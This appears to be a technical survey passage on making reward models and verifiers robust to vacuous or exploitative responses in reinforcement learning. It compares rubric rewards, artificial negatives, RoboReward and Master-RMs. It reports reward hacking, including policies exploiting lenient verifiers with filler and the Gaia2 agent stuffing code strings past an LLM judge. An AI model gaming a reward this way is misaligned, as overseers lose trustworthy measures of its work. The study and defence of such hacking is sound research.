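A rubric is a list of criteria for one question, and the reward depends on how many of them a response meets. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics for questions about images. If a program can check a criterion, the reward model only copies the relevant value out of the response, and the program compares it with the target. The model scores the other criteria itself, giving each 0, 0.5 or 1.

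The researchers tested this reward model with 1,000 abnormal responses, 250 in each of four categories. One category has no final answer, another is fluent but off topic, and a third is wrong but plausible. The fourth consists of responses that a red-team search designed to earn credit they don't deserve. For the first three, they used this procedure:

1. A language model receives a question, its rubric and an ordinary response, and rewrites the response to fit the category.
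2. The same model then marks the rewritten response against every criterion. Some criteria can still receive credit, since a response with one wrong answer may get other things right.
3. Two other language models independently check these marks and whether the response fits its category.
4. Simple programs remove responses that contain the target answer by accident.

One question shows a diagram of a coal-fired power plant and asks which component uses coal and water to make steam. The correct answer is the boiler. The response describes combustion and heat at length, mentions the "main heat exchange vessel", and adds that its exact label depends on the terminology, but it never names the boiler. When the grading model had to copy out the response's answer, it found none and the program gave 0, but when it judged the response itself, it gave full credit because the description matched what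 a boiler does.

This kind of negative is much closer to a real attempt than a colon or an opener is, so its label is less certain. Some people might give the boiler response partial credit. The researchers also say that a response in the first category may mention the correct answer several times while working through the problem, as long as it never selects that answer. Whether such a response deserves a 0 depends on the rubric.

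The next table gives accuracy on ordinary responses and false positive rates on the four abnormal categories, all in per cent:

| Set-up | Ordinary responses, accuracy | No final answer | Off topic | Wrong but plausible | Red team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 18.0 |
| Model can see the image | 94.9 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 18.7 |
| Model can see the target answers | 94.6 | 15.7 | 1.9 | 7.5 | 22.4 |
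| No program to check answers | 95.3 | 15.1 | 1.9 | 7.1 | 21.2 |

The model wrongly credited responses without a final answer almost eight times as often as off-topic ones, which it rejects easily. If the same holds for preference reward models, RRM's negatives mostly cover the easier problem.

Hiding the target answers reduced the false positive rate on responses without a final answer from 15.7% to 11.5%. This supports the earlier explanation that judges fill in a missing answer from the reference, because a judge can't copy an answer it doesn't have. The differences are modest, however, and with 250 responses per category, a rate of 11.5% has a standard error of about 2 points if each response counts once, so the effect of hiding the image could be due to chance. All four set-ups score within a point of each other on ordinary responses, so those scores again don't reveal the weakness.

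Yu and colleagues used these responses only as a test. They trained their reward model on 18,251 questions with ordinary responses, which several stronger models had scored. The same procedure could produce training data, but a developer would then need new categories or a different generator for the test. Otherwise, the reward model might learn to recognise the generator's style instead of the missing answer.

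### Failures made from successful robot videos

Robotics datasets contain very few negatives. Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million recordings of real robots, contains mostly successful demonstrations. A reward model that learns only from successes can fit its data perfectly by giving every video the top score.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained models to score a video against an instruction, from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). They made failure examples from the successful videos in two ways.

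The first method keeps the video and changes the instruction. In one example, a robot puts a pepper in a pot on the stove. If the instruction is changed to putting the pepper on a shelf, the video shows partial progress, because the robot picked up the pepper. If it is changed to cleaning the pot, the video shows no progress. RRM does the reverse, keeping the instruction and changing the response. Changing the instruction also adds near misses, which random pairing would rarely produce.

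The second way keeps the instruction but cuts the video short at several fixed points. A clipped video is the closest parallel to the first sentence of a solution, because everything in it is right but the robot hasn't finished the task. A fixed cut can come too late, when the robot has already finished, or too early to justify the intended score. Another model therefore checked each new example and discarded those whose scores didn't fit. People verified every example in the test set.

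The researchers used a model with 4 billion parameters to measure how much each kind of negative contributed. The numbers are average errors on the five-point scale, so lower is better. All three trained versions included RoboArena, a set of real robot attempts scored by people, in their training data.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | RoboArena part |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
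| Without clipped videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without any artificial negatives | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| None (the original model) | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Training without artificial negatives made the model much worse. The failures it saw in RoboArena all came from one type of robot, and the successes from other robots probably taught it to score those robots' videos highly whatever the outcome. Using only changed instructions as negatives brought the error back to about its starting level, and adding clipped videos reduced it further.

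These results probably overstate the benefit for real failures. The benchmark contains artificial negatives made by the same procedure as those in the training data, so a model trained on that data has an advantage. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, training on artificial negatives made almost no difference.

Tests on a real robot offer some independent support. With rewards from the 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward, a policy's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. Human rewards raised the rates to 75% and 90%, while rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google robotics model that wasn't trained on these negatives, raised them only to 10% and 45%. The tests don't show how much of the improvement the negatives caused, because the two models differ in many other ways and the researchers didn't train a policy with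 a version of RoboReward trained without the negatives. Each rate also comes from only 20 trials.

### Which construction suits vacuous responses?

The five methods differ in how certain their labels are, what they cost, and how close their negatives come to a response with no content:

| Method | Certainty of the label | Cost | Relation to vacuous responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from other prompts (RRM) | High, except for refusals and stock replies | Very low: shuffling and one scoring pass | Covers off-topic text, but not blanks or openers |
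| One attribute changed (Crome) | Depends on the rewrite | Several model calls per pair | Mostly weaker answers |
| Search with the reward model (REFORM) | Lowest without human checks | A second policy and up to $k$ scores per token | Only if the policy proposes them |
| Avoided answers (Yu and colleagues) | Fairly high after three checks, but some cases are debatable | At least three model calls per response | Covers evasive and off-topic text |
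| Changed instructions and clipped videos (RoboReward) | Fairly high after a model's check | Several model calls per video | Clipped videos are close to unfinished answers |

None of them deliberately adds blanks, lone symbols or bare openers. For a preference reward model, a developer could pair a correct solution with a blank, or with that solution's first sentence, and label the full solution as the winner. These pairs would take almost no effort to make, and their labels would be about as certain as those in a verifier's training data.

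Labelling every attempt, however flawed, as better than filler would sometimes be wrong, because people may reasonably prefer an empty reply to a harmful or confidently false one. For an honest but mistaken attempt at a mathematical problem, a tie with filler is a safer label. If filler scores the same as a wrong attempt and less than a correct one, a policy that is sometimes right scores higher on average by attempting the problem.

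As with verifiers, length shouldn't predict the label, so some pairs should contrast a short correct answer with a long passage that never reaches one. Yu and colleagues' procedure already produces such passages.

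## How far does the robustness carry over to other tasks and other kinds of filler?

Zhao's group trained the Master-RMs with only one kind of added negative, the first sentence of a GPT-4o-mini solution to an exam question. A developer needs the verifier to reject other kinds of filler, on other questions and perhaps with a different prompt or base model. The verifier also has to keep rejecting filler while the policy is being trained, when the policy may produce responses that no test included. The evidence is much better for some of these kinds of transfer than for others.

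### New subject matter

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the robustness generalises to unseen datasets, because the Master-RMs have zero or near-zero false positive rates on most of the five question sets. This table gives the average rate over the ten vacuous responses, followed by the worst rate for a single response, in per cent. Multi-sub RM was trained on the same ordinary data as the Master-RMs, but without the invalid negatives.

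| Questions | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM-7B | Master-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 0.1 / 0.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 5.2 / 11.5 | 0.7 / 2.9 | 3.6 / 5.4 |
| GSM8K | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| MATH | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| AIME | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

Multi-sub RM already rejected nearly all the filler on four of the five sets, so the negatives could make a noticeable improvement only on the fifth, NaturalReasoning. The zeros on mathematics are encouraging for anyone who wants to use these verifiers, but they are not evidence that the negatives work on new subjects.

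NaturalReasoning is also the set least like the training data, which came from school mathematics and the same college exams as Multi-subject RLVR. Each verifier judged ten responses to each of the set's 5,000 questions. Of these 50,000 responses, Multi-sub RM wrongly accepted about 2,600 and Master-RM-7B about 370. This is good evidence that the robustness transfers to new subject matter, although it comes from one set of questions and one training run per verifier.

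Master-RM-32B accepted 3.6% of the filler there, but without a version trained on the ordinary data alone, we can't tell whether the negatives helped.

All five sets have reference answers, so the results don't apply to open-ended chat, where the reward model has nothing to compare a response with.

A verifier used on a new subject also has to recognise correct answers, because training favours filler whenever it scores higher than real attempts. Aggarwal and colleagues tested verifiers on Principia VerifyBench, whose answers are mathematical objects such as matrices and piecewise functions. General-Verifier and CompassVerifier, both trained as verifiers, agreed with the human labels less than 90% of the time, mainly because they rejected correct answers. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, agreed 92.3% of the time, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed 95.2% of the time.

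Multi-sub RM's performance also varies with the type of answer. In a test by Liu and colleagues, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 86.5% on multiple-choice questions but 27.1% when the answer was a sequence of items. The Master-RMs may have the same weakness, since they share its ordinary training data.

Filler can come to earn more than a real attempt when the verifier rejects more correct answers, even if it is no more lenient towards filler. Suppose a policy solves 20% of a set of problems and the verifier accepts no wrong attempts. A real attempt earns 0.19 on average if the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers, but 0.10 if it accepts only half of them. Filler that passes on 11.5% of questions would earn less than a real attempt in the first case and more in the second. Filler that passes on 2.9% would earn less in both cases.

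### New kinds of filler

The results on NaturalReasoning show which of the ten test responses the verifiers learned to reject. These are the false positive rates in per cent:

| Response | Multi-sub RM | Master-RM-7B | Master-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 11.5 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Full stop | 1.2 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Comma | 1.9 | 0.8 | 5.1 |
| Colon | 11.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| "Thought process:" | 10.9 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
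| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Solution" | 6.0 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| Chinese word for "solution" | 0.0 | 0.3 | 4.3 |
| Japanese word for "solution" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Spanish "respuesta" | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5.4 |

Master-RM-7B accepted blanks, colons and English openers much less often than Multi-sub RM did. Blanks and colons look nothing like the cut sentences, so the robustness did transfer to new kinds of filler. The words in other languages aren't a test of transfer, because Multi-sub RM already rejected them almost every time.

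The cut sentences fit three rules equally well: reject any response with no answer, reject any short response, or reject any response that sounds like the start of a solution.

The table is some evidence against the rule about length. A verifier that rejected responses for being short should reject a colon at least as reliably as a seven-word sentence, but both Master-RMs rejected "Let's solve this problem step by step." every time and still accepted some colons. This opener is the test response most like the cut sentences, so the verifiers may have learned partly from wording. But wording alone can't explain why Master-RM-7B stopped accepting blank responses, because they contain no words.

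A better test would vary length and content separately. For the question about Mr. Wang's insurance, whose reference answer is 6,000 yuan, each rule predicts a different set of verdicts:

| Response | Rejects if there is no answer | Rejects if short | Rejects if it sounds like an opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "6,000" | YES | NO | YES |
| The cut sentence, then "The premium is 6,000 yuan." | YES | YES | NO |
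| Three paragraphs on how premiums work | NO | YES | YES |
| A colon | NO | NO | YES |

Master-RM-7B's output for the three paragraphs is the hardest to predict, because the published tests include no long filler. Policy models have produced such filler, including random characters and invented usage policies.

Filler can also come at the end of a response. Zhao and colleagues mention phrases that signal reflection, self-checking or backtracking, but leave them for future work. These could be a particular problem for the Master-RMs, because their prompt describes the response as the final step only. If a developer passes on just the last line, as the prompt implies, the entire response being scored could be a phrase like "Let me check this result again."

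### A different prompt

Liu and colleagues tested how well verifiers perform with an unfamiliar prompt, using the hard part of VerifyBench. In one condition, Multi-sub RM and xVerify used their own training prompts, and the other models used CompassVerifier's. In the other, every model used VerifyBench's prompt. All figures are in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy, first condition | F1, first condition | F1, VerifyBench's prompt |
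|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sub RM | 82.4 | 68.9 | No score |
| xVerify-8B-I | 83.2 | 70.7 | No score |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 87.4 | 77.4 | 75.0 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 88.1 | 79.0 | 73.3 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 89.7 | 81.1 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78.5 | 61.7 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.8 | 62.2 | 60.9 |

Multi-sub RM and xVerify have no scores with VerifyBench's prompt because they completely failed to follow its instructions. With that prompt, all three CompassVerifiers kept an accuracy above 86%, but their F1 scores fell further, by 2.4 to 6.8 points.

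To train the CompassVerifiers, Liu's group collected prompts for more than 20 types of task from public datasets and real use, then varied their style, length, formality and amount of detail. They used DeepSeek-V3 to paraphrase and restructure the prompts, and mixed the versions at random during training. They credit this variety for the stable accuracy, which is plausible. But they didn't train a CompassVerifier without it, and the CompassVerifiers differ from Multi-sub RM in many other ways.

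The Master-RMs probably share Multi-sub RM's limitation, since they use the same prompt and the same ordinary data. If so, a developer who changed the prompt would probably notice immediately, because the verifier would stop returning usable verdicts. A verifier that still answers YES or NO but judges less accurately is more dangerous, because the error is harder to notice. The untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.2% on the hard part of VerifyBench with the general prompt of Zhao and colleagues, but 65.4% and 60.9% with the two prompts in Liu's test.

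None of these scores measures how verifiers handle filler. The hard part of VerifyBench consists mostly of real attempts, so CompassVerifier could keep its accuracy there and still accept a lone colon more often under the new prompt. Removing the question from Qwen2.5-72B's prompt showed how much a prompt can affect whether filler is accepted. Until someone tests a Master-RM with other prompts, its low rates have been shown only for the prompt it was trained with.

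### Other base models

Multi-sub RM, both Master-RMs and all three CompassVerifiers started from Qwen2.5 models, so the evidence covers only one model family. The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM also started from a model that already rejected most filler. LLaMA3-8B, which is about the same size but accepted most filler, would be a harder test of the Master-RM recipe.

There is some reason to expect the recipe to work on such a model, because a more lenient model would at first learn more from each cut sentence. But that doesn't show how many errors would remain after one pass through the data.

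The base model matters even within one family. The two Master-RMs had the same training data, but on NaturalReasoning the 32-billion-parameter verifier accepted filler about five times as often as the smaller one. The larger Master-RM also accepted full stops, commas and the three foreign words more often than Multi-sub RM (4.3% against 0.0% for the Chinese word), which was trained without invalid negatives.

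The larger verifier may have started with more errors, since untrained Qwen2.5 models accept more filler at 32 billion parameters than at 7 billion. It may also have needed different training settings. In either case, adding 20,000 negatives doesn't guarantee the same robustness in another model, even one that judges ordinary answers better, so newer base models need the same check.

### From a static test to training

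A low false positive rate on ten strings is useful only if it prevents a policy from exploiting the verifier. xVerify provides the best evidence that it can: it almost never accepted filler in static tests, and no policy learned to exploit it in seven training runs. The Master-RMs have not been tested in this way during training, but their static false positive rates on mathematics are just as low, so similar results seem likely on mathematics.

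The average rate still poorly predicts what happens in training. Training maximizes the probability that the verifier accepts a response. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that, for verifiers that accept every correct answer, this objective doesn't distinguish a correct answer from an accepted wrong one. The objective doesn't determine which of the accepted errors will spread.

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this with a transformer of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible response. The model learned to answer 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong one. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, without changing the false positive rate.

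Before training, about 13% of the accepted responses were wrong. Training reduced this share to an average of 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but the share rose to 16.0% when all the problems shared one wrong answer. In the shared case, the model's true accuracy was 84.0% instead of 97.4%.

The difference arises because one set of parameters produces the answers to every problem. If the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, training makes that answer more likely on the others too, and each rejection makes it less likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

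Under simplifying assumptions, the push on a shared wrong answer is roughly proportional to

$$u - \bar{V},$$

where $u$ is the share of problems on which the verifier accepts that answer and $\bar{V}$ is the share of all the policy's responses that it accepts. This is the same comparison as $f - A$ in the earlier threshold for filler, derived in a different way. As the policy improves, $\bar{V}$ rises, so an error that spreads early in training may later die out.

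The experiment is simplified, and its results with a fully shared wrong answer varied widely. In the median run, the share of wrong answers among accepted responses was 11%, slightly below where it started, but in one run it reached 56%. At three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The researchers also put a few examples of the wrong answers into the model's initial training.

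Still, the result supports using vacuous responses as negatives. A policy can give the same filler to every question, so filler is the clearest example of a shared wrong answer. Removing such errors should help more than removing the same number of scattered ones. When Li and colleagues compared two verifier corrections that removed the same number of errors, the policies' true accuracy differed by up to 38 points.

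### CompassVerifier as a source of reward

Liu and colleagues did train policies against a verifier whose training data included invalid responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on Open-S1, a set of difficult mathematical problems, after removing those with whole-number answers. Math-Verify graded the final tests, and each score is an average over 32 attempts per problem, in per cent:

| Source of reward | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
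|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 2.7 | 1.8 | 34.1 |
| Math-Verify | 8.9 | 7.2 | 63.1 |
| Multi-sub RM | 17.4 | 16.2 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.6 | 15.4 | 81.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19.8 | 16.6 | 81.2 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 21.2 | 17.2 | 83.3 |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 21.2 | 17.3 | 82.2 |

The policies trained with CompassVerifier didn't collapse into filler, because Math-Verify would have marked nearly all of it wrong. But Liu's group doesn't report how often the policies wrote vacuous responses, and the scores give only a loose upper limit. With CompassVerifier-32B, at most 16.7% of the responses on MATH500 and 78.8% on the 2024 AIME could have been vacuous. The limit is loosest on hard questions, where a policy gains the most from filler.

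The experiment also can't show that the invalid examples protected the verifier, because the policies trained against ordinary judges didn't collapse either. Qwen2.5-32B had no training as a verifier, and in Zhao's static tests it accepted more filler than the mid-sized models. The policy trained against it still came within two points of the best score on every test.

One possible reason is that the training prompt required a boxed final answer and the researchers checked for the box. A bare opener would fail this check whatever score the verifier gave it. To show a benefit from the invalid examples, an experiment needs a comparison verifier that fails under the same conditions.

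### A verifier that helps on one dataset and harms on another

Aggarwal and colleagues give a clearer example of a static score that didn't predict the results of training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two datasets, using three sources of reward. DeepScaleR has mostly short, numerical answers, while the Principia Collection requires equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. The scores are averages over several mathematics and science tests, and the model scored 13.3 before training.

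| Source of reward | Agreement with people on Principia VerifyBench (%) | After DeepScaleR | After the Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 5.95 | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| General-Verifier | 82.74 | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.24 | 30.5 | 31.8 |

On DeepScaleR, the choice of verifier made little difference. On the Principia Collection, training with General-Verifier made the policy worse, even though the verifier had agreed with people on more than 80% of the answers in the static test. Math-Verify did far worse in that test, but training with it improved the policy slightly.

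The static test exaggerates Math-Verify's weakness because it contains only answers on which Math-Verify and o3 disagreed. The type of error probably matters too. Math-Verify mostly rejects correct answers, which gives the policy less to learn from, whereas the policy can learn something wrong from General-Verifier's false positives. Aggarwal's group concludes that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage, but Math-Verify's result suggests that the damage depends on which errors the verifier makes.

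Without a description of what the policy wrote, the cause of its failure is uncertain. Filler could explain it, since General-Verifier very often accepted blanks and "Thought process:" in Zhao's mathematical tests, and the policy's score on the 2024 AIME fell from 12.5% to 0.4%. But its score on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, rose from 18.1% to 31.1%, so it can't have been answering everything with filler.

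Such failures are easier to detect when an exact verifier is available. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a policy with 4 billion parameters against deliberately degraded verifiers, while an exact verifier scored every response without affecting the training reward, so the difference between the two scores was visible at every step. Compared with training on exact rewards, training with one lenient verifier reduced the true reward in every repeated run, and a second lenient verifier did more harm. These verifiers were built for the experiment and weren't trained on invalid negatives, so the results confirm that lenient errors are dangerous but don't test such training as a remedy.

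### Agent tasks

Software agents act through tools, for example to send a message or change a calendar entry. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, reports a case of reward hacking in which the text was far from empty. Its verifier used a language model to judge the content of some actions. During reinforcement learning on search tasks, which require only one change, the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its actions, and the judge accepted them.

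The developers fixed the problem by adding the same check of the content's style to every task, and the agent stopped exploiting the verifier in later experiments. They did not retrain the judge on labelled examples, so this is evidence for adding a check, not for training on invalid negatives.

The case also shows a gap in the Master-RM tests. All ten of Zhao's test responses are very short, while the agent's successful filler was long and complicated. A verifier that had learned to reject colons and openers might still accept filler like the agent's.

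### Training the reward model on the policy's own responses

A developer can't list every kind of filler in advance, but can train a reward model on responses from the same policy it will later reward, which is called on-policy training. Aggarwal and colleagues used on-policy training for a reward model that reasons before comparing several responses. They first trained this model by reinforcement learning on judgments with known answers, then used its comparisons to reward the policy.

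On-policy training of the reward model reportedly produced better policies than training it on responses from other models or using an untrained judge, including the larger GPT-OSS-120B. This is encouraging for reward models in general, because on-policy training teaches them about the kinds of mistakes they will have to judge. But the comparison measures how well the policies performed, not how often the reward model accepted filler.

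Responses sampled from the policy before training will include very little filler. In Lyu's experiments, only 19 of 174,760 responses from the starting policy matched a known kind of filler. At that rate, a dataset the size of Su's (160,000 examples) would contain about 17 filler responses, compared with the 20,000 negatives that Zhao's group added. Training on the starting policy's responses is therefore no substitute for adding invalid negatives.

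Responses collected later in training would be more useful, because filler becomes common once the policy starts to exploit it. A developer could check the highly rewarded responses at regular intervals, label the vacuous ones as invalid and train the reward model on them before continuing. The labels would have to come from people, a rule or a different judge, since the reward model has just given these responses high scores.

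The reward model would also have to be updated often, since one of Cheng's runs collapsed only five policy updates after the first signs of trouble. If the reward model is updated only every few hundred steps, the policy could collapse long before the next update. Each update needs some ordinary responses with correct labels, because a reward model trained only on new negatives could start rejecting good answers.
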